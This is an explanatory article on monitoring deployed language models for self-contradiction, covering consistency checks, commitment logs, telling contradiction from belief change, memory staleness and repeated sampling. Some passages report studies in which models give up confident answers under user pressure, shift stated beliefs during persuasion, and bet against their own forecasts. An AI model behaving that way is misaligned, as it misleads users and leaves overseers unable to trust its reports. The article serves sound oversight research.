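# Monitoring a deployed model's beliefs by searching for contradictions

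## What a contradiction can show about a model

A contradiction monitor looks for errors in a language model's statements by comparing them with one another instead of with the facts. Language models are the programs behind chatbots and AI agents. A deployed model may produce thousands of statements a week, and for many of them nobody has a correct answer to compare against. Some are about the future, some would take an expert days to verify, and some go beyond what any available expert knows.

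Comparing a model's statements can reveal an error even when the reader can't check them against the facts. Suppose a model helps to run a company's servers. On Monday it writes that the nightly backup always finishes before the software build starts. On Wednesday it writes that the build starts at 1:00, and on Friday that the backup runs until 2:00. Any two of these statements are consistent, but all three can't be true of the same schedule. If they do describe the same schedule, a reader who has never seen the servers can tell that at least one is false, but can't tell which, or whether more than one is.

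Two statements that clash may be contradictories or contraries. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contradiction* (2006), exactly one of two contradictory statements is true, as with "she is sitting" and "she is not sitting". Contrary statements cannot both be true but may both be false. For example, a dog cannot be both black and white, but it may be neither. Clashes in a model's output will often be contraries. If the model gives the build time as 1:00 in one place and 3:00 in another, the build may start at 4:00. The clash proves that at least one of the statements is wrong, but it does not support the other.

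### From a clash to a test

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, turned this observation into a general test. They had in mind models that outperform people at some task, where human judgement can no longer serve as the standard. Write f for the model, x₁, …, xₙ for some questions, and y₁, …, yₙ for the true answers, which exist but which nobody knows. The tester picks a relation P among questions, one that a person can verify, and a relation Q among answers, such that

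P(x₁, …, xₙ) implies Q(y₁, …, yₙ).

A rule of this form is a *consistency check*. The tester asks the model questions for which P holds and checks whether Q holds among its answers f(x₁), …, f(xₙ). If Q doesn't hold, those answers are a *violation*, and at least one of them must be wrong, because Q holds among the true answers y₁, …, yₙ. The tester can conclude this without knowing any of the true answers.

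Their example uses two forecasting questions, "Will Argentina win the 2026 FIFA World Cup?" and "Will Argentina survive the group stage?" The relation P is that a team can't win the tournament without surviving the group stage. The relation Q is that the second probability must be at least as high as the first. If a model gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning but a 40% chance of surviving the group stage, at least one of the two forecasts is wrong.

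When a model's answers are probabilities, two of them can be wrong together even if the outcome refutes neither. Argentina survived the group stage and reached the final, where it lost 1-0 to Spain on July 19, 2026 (PBS News, *PHOTOS*, 2026). That result on its own refutes neither a 50% forecast that Argentina would win the tournament nor a 40% forecast that it would survive the group stage, since each forecast allows for both outcomes. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) requires the relation among forecasts to hold however the questions turn out, and for any forecaster who gauges the real uncertainty correctly. No such forecaster could give both of these answers, and a checker could have detected this before the first match.

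Many other rules work the same way. A model should give the same answer to two wordings of one question. Its forecast of the men's 100-metre world record should never be slower for a later year than for an earlier one. A chess engine should give a position the same evaluation after White and Black swap set-ups, and an amateur can verify the swap even when the engine plays better than any human. The method is therefore usable on strong models, because a person may be able to see easily how the questions are related without knowing the answers.

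Software engineers call this approach metamorphic testing. They run a program on related inputs and check whether the outputs relate to each other as they should, because they don't know what any single output should be. *JevBench* (Feng, 2026) applies the approach to models that return probabilities. It adds the useful restriction that each test changes only the question and keeps the underlying case, such as a customer's message, fixed. If the message also changed, the answers might differ for a good reason.

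The framework assumes that asking a question doesn't change its correct answer. Fluri and colleagues name an exception, predictions that influence what they predict. A model's forecast that a bank will fail can help cause the failure by prompting depositors to withdraw their money, and a forecast that the bank will survive might help it survive. Different answers could therefore each be correct once given. A check that questions copies of the model in parallel doesn't account for this.

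### Beliefs and commitments

Claiming that a model contradicts itself requires saying what it holds true. In *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) preferred the word "belief" to "knowledge", partly because knowledge is traditionally defined as justified true belief, and it is harder to argue that a model knows something than that it believes it. They borrowed a modest definition from philosophy, in which a belief is an informational state, separate from any wish or goal, in a system that shows some logical consistency, among other properties. A contradiction shows that the model has made a false statement. Because these properties come in degrees, enough contradictions would also cast doubt on whether the model has beliefs about the subject at all.

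A single answer is also weak evidence of what a model believes. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, treat a belief as a hidden degree of confidence between 0 and 1, which each answer reflects only noisily. A model may say an event is 60% likely and then turn down a bet that would be attractive at that probability. Smolin and Wilder also ask whether a belief belongs to the underlying model, to one running copy with its conversation so far, or to a persona that the model has taken on. If beliefs belong to running copies, a clash between two conversations is more like two people disagreeing than one person contradicting herself. The argument from P and Q holds in every case because it concerns only the answers, at least one of which is wrong.

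These difficulties are a reason to work with stated beliefs instead. A *stated belief* is what the model says or implies is true when asked, which may differ from what it represents internally. A *commitment* is a single claim extracted from an output, together with its date, context and scope. The *belief set* is all the commitments the checker currently holds the model to.

*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* (Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan, 2026) treats a model's answers as commitments. The model receives a set of facts and labels further statements as entailed by the facts, contradicted by them, or unknown. "Entailed" commits the model to the statement, and "contradicted" commits it to the statement's negation. "Unknown" adds no commitment, so a model that always answered "unknown" could never contradict itself. The checker combines the commitments with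 the given facts and tests whether the full set is *satisfiable*, meaning that all of it can be true together. Checking statements two at a time is not enough, because every pair can be satisfiable even when the full set is not, as with the three sentences about the backup.

An earlier version of the growing belief set appears in *BeliefBank* (2021), where Kassner and colleagues gave a model a stream of sentences to label true or false. Their system accumulated the labels and checked them against a list of constraints between sentences. Each constraint had its own penalty, so some violations could count more than others.

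### Sound and complete checkers

A checker can make two kinds of error. It can report a violation where the statements do not conflict, which is a *false alarm*, or it can miss a real violation. A checker is *sound* if every violation it reports is real, and *complete* if it finds every real violation. Neither property is enough alone, since a checker that never reports anything is sound, and one that reports every possible combination of statements as a violation is complete.

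Fluri and colleagues favour soundness. They mostly use rules that hold without exception, and accept that they will find fewer errors. Even then, a false alarm can occur if the questions do not actually satisfy the relation P. An automatically generated paraphrase, for example, may describe a slightly different event. In the server example, somebody may have rescheduled both jobs on Thursday to run two hours later. The backup, which had ended at midnight, would then end at 2:00 and the build would start at 3:00, so the model would have been right all week. Looser rules flag more suspicious cases, which people can then vet. They suit a monitor that feeds a review queue better than one that shuts the model off.

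### Consistency is not truth

Consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a model to be trustworthy. A sound checker can show that at least one statement is false, but not that the rest are true, because false statements can be consistent with one another. Feng gives the extreme case of a model that ignores its input and assigns equal probability to every permitted answer. Asked whether a customer wants a refund, it answers 50%, and it gives the same answer when asked whether the customer does not want one. The two probabilities add up to one, as they should, but carry no information about the customer.

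The word "consistency" can cause confusion here. Novikova, Anderson and colleagues (2025) surveyed the field in *Consistency in Language Models* and found no agreed definition of it. Some researchers call a model consistent when it gives opposite answers to opposite statements, or the same answer to equivalent ones. Others call a summary "factually consistent" when it agrees with the document it summarises. This second use compares the output with an outside source, so it is closer to a test of truth. A contradiction monitor in the strict sense uses no outside source.

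What counts as a contradiction also depends on whether the model makes flat statements or gives probabilities. Flat statements are logically consistent if they can all be true at once. Probabilities are *coherent* if they obey the laws of probability, so that no set of bets against them is certain to win. In an example from Paleka and colleagues, a model gives a probability of 0.5 that one candidate will win and 0.7 that anyone else will. The model has made no flat statement about the result, but its probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 1.2 instead of 1.

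Violations of this sort can be measured. In one of Feng's worked examples, a model gives 80% to a statement and 25% to its negation, which together exceed the required 100% by 5 percentage points. In another, it gives 60% to one claim, 70% to a second, and 66% to both together, which is 6 points too high because a conjunction can't be more probable than either part. With a tolerance of 5 points, the first set of answers just passes and the second fails. Some tolerance is unavoidable because a model with any randomness may answer 48% on one run and 50% on the next, and Paleka and colleagues see no reason to discard a forecaster over that difference.

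Logical and probabilistic consistency can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Paradoxes* traces one such case to D. C. Makinson, who in 1965 discussed the mathematician Raymond Wilder's apology for the errors in his own book. Wilder reasonably believed both that each assertion in the book was true and that at least one was false. Those beliefs cannot all be true. Suppose a model has made 1,000 independent statements, each with a 99% chance of being true. About ten will be false on average, and the chance that all are true is below one in 20,000. It would be sensible for the model to add "some of what I have told you is wrong", but doing so would make its belief set unsatisfiable.

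The philosopher Henry Kyburg, who accepted that a reasonable person may have jointly inconsistent beliefs, could reply that inconsistency is tolerable when it is spread thinly over many claims but troubling when it is confined to a few. That seems the right attitude for a monitor too. An engineer who finds a conflict among three statements about a backup knows where to look, but learns little from a conflict that arises only when all thousand statements are combined with the admission of error.

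### The monitor as a loop

A monitor repeats the same cycle for as long as the model is in use. When the model makes a statement, the checker records the commitments in it. The checker then chooses what to test them against, either earlier commitments or the model's answers to new questions. It applies its consistency checks, reports any violation, and moves on to the next statement.

For the fresh questions, Paleka and colleagues built a pipeline that starts with a base question and derives logically related ones, such as its negation or its combination with another event. The pipeline asks each question separately, then scores the answers as a group. Asking separately matters because a model that sees a question and its negation together can fit one answer to the other.

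A report of a contradiction is most useful when it includes only the statements that conflict. Salla and colleagues use a solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical statements can all be true together, to return a subset of the model's commitments that are already incompatible given the facts. An engineer might get back just the three sentences about the backup from months of output. Their system then revises the model's answers until the conflict disappears. A monitor has reason to keep a record of the original conflict, since the revised answers may be consistent but still false.

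Evidence of a violation can come from repeated answers, related answers or internal activations. Repeated answers show whether the model gives the same reply when a checker asks the same question again. Related answers show whether its replies to different questions fit together as logic or probability requires. Internal activations are the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and a *probe* (a small classifier trained on them) may show that the model treats one statement as true without ruling out another that conflicts with it. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of "Oslo is in Norway" and "Oslo is in Sweden".

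The loop is practical only if it is incremental. D'Ambrosio (2013), in *Incremental Probabilistic Inference*, calls a system incremental to the extent that it uses the results of earlier computations to reduce the work of later ones or improve their results. Suppose a checker has compared every pair among 1,000 commitments. When one more arrives, any new clashing pair must include it, so the checker needs only 1,000 comparisons instead of the 500,500 it would take to recheck every pair. Finding clashes among three statements takes more work because the new commitment creates 499,500 new trios, so the checker has to choose which ones to check. Some earlier results also remain valid when the belief set changes. A satisfiable set stays satisfiable when the checker removes a commitment, and an unsatisfiable set stays unsatisfiable when it adds one.

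D'Ambrosio distinguishes several ways a system can be incremental, and a monitor should be incremental in at least three of them. New evidence should update the existing state instead of requiring a restart. Partial results from one query should help with the next. Extra time should refine the result, so that the operator can stop whenever time runs out and keep every conflict found so far. If the search finds no conflicts, that rarely proves there are none.

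## Recording statements over time and telling contradiction from change

A checker needs a usable record of a model's statements before it can compare them. One paragraph of a code review may contain six claims, including one about another project and one that only repeats what a user said. The checker has to split the text into single claims, work out what each is about, and store them so that it can find related claims months later. An error in any of these steps can cause a false alarm or hide a real violation, even if the logic for comparing claims is good.

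### From an output to a commitment

The usual unit is an *atomic fact*, a short statement that carries one piece of information and makes sense on its own. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (Semnani, Burapacheep and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to split Wikipedia passages into atomic facts so that contradictions among them could be found, much as a monitor would do with a model's output. The 10,000 passages yielded 89,300 facts, and a filter kept the 1,880 that seemed most likely to conflict with something. People then checked whether each of these faithfully reflected its passage, and only 955 did. The filter probably kept a disproportionate share of the bad extractions, because a garbled fact is more likely to conflict with good ones. A monitor's filter would do the same, so every commitment should keep a link to the sentence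 it came from.

A commitment also needs a scope. *SKG-Eval* (Shil and Samui, 2026) checks conversations by turning each reply into triples of subject, relation and object, such as "API, uses, REST". Each triple carries the number of the turn it came from and several labels. One marks it as a statement, a piece of advice or a hypothetical. Another marks the property as exclusive if it can have only one value at a time, like a person's date of birth, or additive if it can have several, like the languages a person speaks.

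Suppose a model helps a company with two projects, a billing system and an online shop. Each has an API, the interface through which other programs request its data, and REST and GraphQL are two ways of designing one. The log holds four commitments:

| Entry | Written on | Claim | Project | Date described |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2 March | The API uses REST | Billing | 2 March |
| B | 9 March | The API uses GraphQL | Shop | 9 March |
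| C | 20 April | The API uses GraphQL | Billing | 20 April |
| D | 20 April | The API used GraphQL | Billing | 2 March |

A and B don't conflict, because they are about different APIs. A and C could both be true if the team moved billing to GraphQL in between. A and D conflict even though the model wrote them seven weeks apart, because both describe 2 March. This assumes that "uses" means "uses only", since a team can offer both designs side by side. To tell these cases apart, the log needs to record both when the model made each claim and what time the claim describes.

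The project column can easily be lost during extraction. SKG-Eval identifies a subject by its wording, and its extraction rules strip possessives, so "the shop's API" may become just "API". Shil and Samui built SKG-Eval for single conversations, where this is tolerable, but across a company it would cause constant false alarms. CLAIRE, a system by Semnani and colleagues, has a separate step that gathers context to distinguish people and things with similar names.

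The checker can follow up on A and C by asking the model, in a new conversation, whether the billing API's design changed between 2 March and 20 April. If the answer is no, and the API has only one design at a time, A, C and this answer can't all be true.

### Finding related claims and judging them

Comparing each new commitment with all the earlier ones takes a lot of computation if each comparison requires a call to a language model. Most systems therefore first retrieve a few candidates. They represent each claim as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings, and retrieve the claims whose embeddings are nearest to that of the new one. CLAIRE alternates between searching and judging, so that information from one article can guide the next search.

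Comparing new statements only with similar stored ones misses some real contradictions. *Accurate and Efficient Long-Term Memory for LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested MOSAIC, a memory system that makes this kind of comparison, on medical guidelines for high blood pressure with 50 planted errors. MOSAIC caught 33. About 60% of the misses were logical contradictions between entries too far apart for the search to pair them, and the rest were mostly plausible but wrong numbers.

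Once the checker has two candidates, it can compare them using rules or a language model. SKG-Eval uses a language model only to extract triples, then runs a fixed sequence of tests for negation, opposites such as "increases" and "decreases", mismatched numbers and competing values of an exclusive property. The same triples always give the same result, and each alarm comes with the rule that triggered it. But the rules can flag compatible statements as contradictions if the records leave out relevant conditions. Shil and Samui's examples of numerical conflict include claims that something boils at 100°C and that it boils at 90°C, yet water boils at 100°C at sea level and at 90°C at about 3,000 metres. The negation test also runs before the one that screens out hypotheticals, so "suppose the API does not use REST" could count as a contradiction of "the API uses REST".

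A language model used as the judge can take more of the context into account, but it may not notice the contradiction. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested small and mid-sized open-weight models on chains of reasoning that contained a contradiction. All five models in its main instruction-tuned group scored zero, and two larger ones, with 24 to 27 billion parameters, did almost as badly. Models trained for reasoning did better, but none reached the benchmark's 95% reliability threshold. The instruction-tuned models seem to have completed the chain without flagging the contradiction. This is a reason to show the judge two isolated claims and ask whether both can be true, rather than give it a long transcript and rely on it to point out contradictions unprompted.

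Extracting statements from a conversation can lose subtle contradictions. *RankJudge* (2026), which generates flawed conversations to test such judges, includes cases where a "primary factor" later becomes "one of several factors". An extractor that reduces both to "X is a factor" removes the contradiction.

CLAIRE flagged 44 facts in a random sample of 700 from Wikipedia, and people confirmed 23 of them as inconsistent, so there was about one false alarm for every confirmed conflict. On a harder benchmark, the best automated system had a 75% chance of scoring a randomly chosen inconsistent fact above a consistent one, compared with 50% for guessing. More than half of the inconsistencies in that benchmark were numerical, and 42% of the numerical ones were off by one, often in a date.

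### Why an answer changes

Suppose the checker has done all this correctly and the model really has given two incompatible answers about the billing API. The model could have done so for several reasons, and the right response depends on the reason.

If the world changed between two conflicting answers, both may be true and there is no violation. If the model gave one of them while playing a character, it may never have asserted it, so that answer should not be logged as a commitment. In the other cases, if both answers are flat statements about the same project and date, at least one is false, but the model may have since corrected the error. Users want a model to correct itself when, for example, it reads the configuration file and finds it was wrong. If a new version of the model disagrees with the previous one, at least one of them is wrong, though neither has contradicted itself. If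 the answers are probabilities, neither has to be a mistake, since 30% before a piece of evidence and 70% after it may both be reasonable.

| Reason for the change | What the log must hold | A way to test it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New evidence | Documents, tool results and messages received in between | Ask again with and without the new material |
| Changed world | The date each claim describes | Ask about both dates in one new conversation |
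| New model version | Version, system prompt and settings | Put the same question to both versions |
| Role-play | Instructions to adopt a character, and the turns before the claim | Ask again outside the role |
| Conversational pressure | The user's objections, and whether they contained any evidence | Ask again without the objections |
| Real contradiction | Both original sentences and their full context | See whether the conflict survives the other tests |

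Plain randomness can also change an answer, which is why a checker should ask more than once before it blames any of these.

The cleanest way to identify a real contradiction is to rule out other explanations for a changed answer in advance. *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026) uses a guessing game in which one model picks a number and answers another's questions about it. The number isn't supposed to change, and the questions give no new evidence about it, so if the answers first imply a number below 5 and later one above 5, the model has contradicted itself. In deployment, the checker has to work out from the log whether the facts changed or the model received new evidence between two statements.

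A good record of the evidence can often help tell contradiction from change. *BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) contains 2,400 simulated histories of 10 to 50 sessions in which a user's opinions stay the same, change after new evidence, contradict earlier ones, or come under pressure from the conversation alone. Annotators recorded any new factual information in each session. The benchmark tests whether a model can follow the *user's* beliefs, but one of its measures would also suit a monitor of the model's own. This measure is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the tracked belief moved, minus the share of sessions without new evidence in which it moved. With access to earlier sessions, two models from 2024, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored +0.42 and +0.63 on a scale from −1 to +1. The benchmark's separate drift score is less useful because, as defined, it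 gives any model the maximum score when the user's belief doesn't change.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?* that a model should revise its beliefs in response to some of what it reads, but not all of it. A log entry that records only "new document received" would make too many contradictions look like justified changes of belief, because the document may be irrelevant.

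A follow-up question can help show whether a model believes what it says in role-play. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) asks a question whose answer should depend on whether the model believes its earlier claim, then labels the reply as consistent with that belief, inconsistent with it, hedged or incoherent. For example, if a model has said in character that billing uses GraphQL, the checker might ask which tool would be best for testing the billing API. An inconsistent reply suggests that the model stated the claim without believing it. A consistent reply is harder to interpret, because the model may still be playing the character.

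When a model gives in to pressure, the log can look as if it corrected a mistake. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, report that persuasion can lead models to adopt beliefs contrary to fact. Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions In Large Language Models*, told models that their answers were wrong and measured whether they defended confident answers more often than unsure ones, with a score of +1 meaning that they always did. GPT-4o averaged 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On one set of factual questions, by one measure of confidence, Llama 3.1 8B scored −0.89, so the more confident it had been in an answer, the more likely it was to give it up. A retraction by such a model is little evidence of which answer was right.

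### Beliefs that move with the conversation

A model's answers can change even when no user is pushing it to change them. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested this by asking a model a question, giving it a task that filled its context (the text it processes when it answers), and then asking the same question again. In the task, the model debated another model, was the target of another model's attempt at persuasion, read a long text, or did research on the web. To measure stated beliefs, they had the model choose between two opposing statements.

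GPT-5 changed its stated belief in 54.7% of cases after ten rounds of debate, and in 72.7% when the other model set out to persuade it by supplying information. Claude Sonnet 4 changed in 24.9% of cases after debate. Reading and research moved GPT-5 less, by 13.5% and 1.7% respectively. Grok 4, which was not in the debates, shifted by 27.2% after reading and 10.8% after research. The debate figures aren't directly comparable with the others, because the debates concerned moral dilemmas and safety requests on which models often disagree, while the reading and research concerned political questions.

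The study measured whether beliefs changed without judging whether they should have, and some of the arguments may have been good, so 54.7% is not a rate of contradiction. The result does show that a monitor comparing answers from the start and end of long conversations will find many differences, most of which will need explaining before anyone can call them errors.

The cause of a change may be hard to find in the log. Geng and colleagues masked the sentences most closely related to each political question before giving the texts to models. With 200 such sentences masked in conservative texts, Grok 4 still shifted in 90% of cases, while DeepSeek-V3.1 shifted in 6.7%. The test covered only six texts and ten topics, but the Grok result suggests that a text's general slant can matter as much as any fact in it. A log that keeps only the passages relevant to a claim could therefore omit the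 cause of the change. It should keep the full context, or at least a reference that lets the checker rebuild it.

The study measured beliefs immediately after each task, so it is unclear how long the shifts last. Their duration matters for monitoring because a shift confined to one conversation is a smaller problem than one that is saved to an agent's memory.

A model may also change its answer after reading new text because it made a reasoning error. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters et al., 2026) reduces this problem by using multiple-choice questions on which every option is acceptable. The score then depends on whether the model's belief stays consistent as the context grows, not on whether it can find the right answer. Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematics improved consistency but also increased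 logical failures, so a monitor that scored only the visible logic of a conversation could rank the more consistent models lower.

### When a model acts against its own statements

An agent's actions are also evidence of its beliefs. Suppose a model writes that billing uses only GraphQL and then sends the billing system a REST request. The request suggests that the model believes billing accepts REST, but it doesn't strictly contradict the earlier statement, because an action is neither true nor false. An action implies a belief only together with a goal, and the model might have sent the request to see whether it would fail. The log should therefore record actions as a separate kind of entry, each with the goal that links it to a belief.

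Geng and colleagues also measured behaviour by giving models tasks in which each choice of tool implied a stance. After debate, GPT-5's behaviour shifted in 40.6% of cases, less often than its stated beliefs did. Claude Sonnet 4's behaviour shifted in 40.0% of cases, compared with 24.9% for its stated beliefs. When another model was persuading them, the models' stated beliefs mostly moved in the early rounds, while their behaviour kept changing throughout the conversation. These averages can't show how often a model said one thing and did another in the same case.

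Pal and colleagues tested whether models bet in line with their own forecasts. They asked models how likely certain future events were, then told them the odds on a prediction market and asked them to bet according to their beliefs. A model that gives an event a 70% chance when the market odds imply 50% should bet on it. Every model bet on the side its own forecast favoured in at most 79% of cases, and the GPT models often bet the other way in a majority of cases. Most of the models could bet correctly on simple cases such as a fair coin. The mismatch was not just noise, since each model tended to choose the same side when the stated goal of the bet changed. A sensible bettor might move their estimate towards the market's odds, but that would be a reason to bet less, not to bet on the opposite side.

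The same study checked whether models change their beliefs by the right *amount*. It gave them part of a patient's record, asked for the probability of diabetes, and then revealed the rest. Bayes' rule fixes what the new probability should be. If p is the earlier probability, and the new evidence has probability a for a diabetic patient and b for anyone else, the updated probability is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

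Suppose a model estimates a 30% chance that a patient has diabetes, and estimates that the new results have a 60% chance of appearing in a diabetic patient and a 20% chance otherwise. After seeing the results, it should move to about 56%. If it moves to 85%, the four estimates are inconsistent, even though the model received new evidence. The typical gap was about 24 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and about 50 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every model except GPT-4o forecast less accurately with the full record than with part of it. These are older models, but the test suits a monitor well because new evidence should excuse only a change of the size that the evidence supports.

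### Facts that expire without notice

The log also has a problem when nobody announces a change. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *implicit conflict* for cases where a later observation invalidates an earlier belief without denying it. For example, a user who once said they cycle to work might say months later that they have broken a leg. The second message doesn't refer to cycling, but the assistant should stop recommending bike routes.

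Their benchmark has 400 such cases, hidden in histories of up to 150,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). In half, the old and new remarks concern the same fact, as when a user who lives in Seattle sets up utilities in Portland. In the rest, a change in one fact undermines another, as with the broken leg. Each case comes with three questions. One asks whether the old belief still holds, another assumes it does, and a third asks for help that depends on the new situation without mentioning that situation or the old belief.

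The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 55.2% right overall, and GPT-5.4 got 15.7%. When both remarks concerned the same fact, Gemini recognised the outdated belief 92% of the time if asked directly, but rejected it only 30% of the time when the question assumed it was still true. A checker's own questions can contain similar false assumptions. "When did billing move to GraphQL?" may lead the model to accept a move that never happened, so the checker should first ask whether the design changed.

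Most of these cases aren't contradictions. The user did cycle to work when they said so, and the right response is to record that this may no longer be true. Some of the inferences are also less certain than the benchmark's definition requires. In one example, a user who had settled in Portland finds a scorpion in their boot during dry heat. This is supposed to show that they no longer live there, but they could be on holiday. A checker that treated every such case as a violation would not be sound.

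Agent memories face the same problem, and many don't check for it. Bhardwaj (2026), in *SuperLocalMemory V3*, found no formal method for detecting contradictions in the memory systems surveyed. These systems return whichever memory best matches the query, even if another memory contradicts it. A system that searches for conflicts can still fail to flag them. Chao and colleagues found that when new evidence arrived, LightMem, the best existing memory system in their test, retrieved the outdated entry in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

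Newer systems make that decision when they save a memory. MOSAIC retrieves the stored entries most similar to a new one and asks a language model whether they conflict in their numbers, meaning or logic. It can then update the old entry, reject the new one, or flag both for a person to review. In the test with planted medical errors, MOSAIC detected 66% of the errors, while six other systems detected 2% to 14%. The other systems ran on GPT-4o and MOSAIC ran on a newer Qwen model, which may explain part of the difference. The test counted only the planted errors that each system found, so the false-alarm rate is unknown.

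Chao and colleagues' prototype, CUPMem, also checks facts related to the one that changed. When a user reports moving, for example, it checks what it has stored about their commute. It marks old entries as active or stale, and records a fact as unknown if the old value is unsafe to rely on and no new one is settled. With GPT-4o mini, it raised the score on their benchmark from 8.7% to 68.0%. A monitor could use the same labels, as long as it keeps the older entry as evidence of what the model used to say.

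For the same reason, a monitor should read the original outputs and not an agent's summary of them. Some agents rewrite their memory after every step, starting from the previous version. *KEEPER* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) followed one such agent and found errors that persisted after the agent had seen evidence against them. Successive summaries may agree because the agent copied the same mistake into each one.

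### Current practice

No research paper up to late 2026 appears to describe a developer running a contradiction monitor on a deployed model. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) proposes using consistency scores before deployment to identify models that may need human oversight. The evidence that a monitor could work therefore comes from separate tests of its parts, on encyclopedia articles, doctored guidelines and simulated conversations. How the parts' errors would combine over months of real use is an open question.

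*Detecting Is Not Resolving* (2026) gives a reason to use the checker rather than let the deployed model report its own conflicts. It tested small open-weight models on documents that contradicted one another over several turns, and found that models which acknowledged the contradiction more often were no more likely to give safe answers.

The closest thing to a field trial is a test of CLAIRE's browser extension, which finds and highlights suspect claims in Wikipedia articles and links to the conflicting evidence. Editors then judge whether the claims are inconsistent. Eight experienced editors each used the extension for half an hour and found 64.7% more inconsistencies than with their usual tools.

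## Asking the same question many times

The simplest consistency check is to ask a model the same question more than once. In Fluri and colleagues' terms, the relation P is that the questions are identical, and the relation Q is that the answers must agree.

Answers can differ because language models choose their words partly at random. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the draw is. At temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token, so repeating a question usually returns the same answer and adds little information.

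### From ten answers to one number

Suppose the checker asks "When did last night's backup end?" ten times, each in a new conversation so that no answer can influence the next. It then has to group the answers by meaning, because "2:00" and "two in the morning" are the same claim. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes how *semantic entropy*, the best-known method, does this. The method takes the answers one at a time, and a small language model judges whether the new answer and an existing group's answer entail each other. The new answer joins the group if they do, and starts a new group if it matches none.

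Say that seven answers give 2:00, two give 3:00 and one gives midnight. If pₖ is the share of answers in group k, the semantic entropy is

H = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ.

The entropy here is −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or about 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats (the unit of entropy for natural logarithms). It would be 0 if all ten answers matched and ln 10, or about 2.30, if all ten differed. *HalluScan* (2026) divides by this maximum to get a score between 0 and 1, which would be 0.35 here.

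Entropy measures how spread out the answers are, which is an imperfect sign of contradiction. An even split between 2:00 and 3:00 has an entropy of only 0.69, lower than the 7–2–1 split, even though the model has no preferred answer. Answers in different groups may also be compatible. "It ended at 2:00" doesn't entail "It ended at 2:00 and covered three databases", so these would form two groups, but both can be true. A monitor can use entropy to choose which questions to examine, but it should check that the answers are incompatible before it reports a violation.

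### Choosing an answer or raising a warning

Repeated sampling became popular as a way to get better answers. *Self-consistency*, introduced by Wang and colleagues in 2022, has a model work through a problem several times and returns the most common final answer. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) gives the rationale that correct answers are more stable across samples than hallucinated ones (fluent statements that are false or have no support). In the backup example, this method would return 2:00 and discard the other three answers, but a monitor needs those three because they show that the model contradicts itself.

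SelfCheckGPT, which Manakul and colleagues published in 2023, samples several outputs and flags the sentences that the other samples contradict. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn and colleagues proposed in 2023 and Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2024, gives one score to the whole set of answers. According to *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Farquhar and colleagues showed that it detects only a subset of hallucinations, known as confabulations. Confabulations are arbitrary errors that tend to change from one sample to the next.

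### How many samples a checker needs

A rare answer is easy to miss. If the model gives some answer 5% of the time, the chance that it never appears in n independent samples is 0.95ⁿ. With ten samples that is 60%. For a 95% chance of seeing the answer at least once, n must satisfy

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4.

The checker therefore needs 59 samples. An answer that appears 1% of the time would take 299.

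By the same arithmetic, if ten out of ten answers match, the model could still answer differently up to 26% of the time, at 95% confidence. The studies below mostly draw between five and fifteen samples, which is enough to find questions a model often answers inconsistently but not those where its answer changes only occasionally. Occasional changes can matter in deployment. If users ask a question 1,000 times a week, about ten of them will get an answer that appears 1% of the time.

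### Results on recent models

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 detectors on the same model outputs, using five samples per question for the methods that need them. The table gives the results for question answering. Each figure is the chance that the detector rates a random wrong answer as riskier than a random right one (50% for guessing).

| Model | SelfCheckGPT | Semantic entropy | Perplexity |
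| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 73.7% | 62.5% | 76.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 69.8% | 66.0% | 71.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.6% | 59.0% | 66.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 62.9% | 58.7% | 67.2% |

Perplexity measures how improbable the model's words were according to its own token probabilities. It needs only one answer and much less computation, yet it beat both resampling methods on all four models. However, a checker can use it only if the provider reveals those probabilities, and many don't. Performance also depends on the task. In mathematics, SelfCheckGPT scored 81% on Llama 3.1 8B, while semantic entropy scored 51%.

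Results on a stronger model are worse. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested GPT-5.4 on seven sets of questions, and standard semantic entropy scored between 48% and 62%. The main problem was that the samples often agreed even when the answer was wrong. Across the models they tested, all the samples fell into a single group, which makes the entropy zero, for 39% of wrong answers on one set and up to 99% on another.

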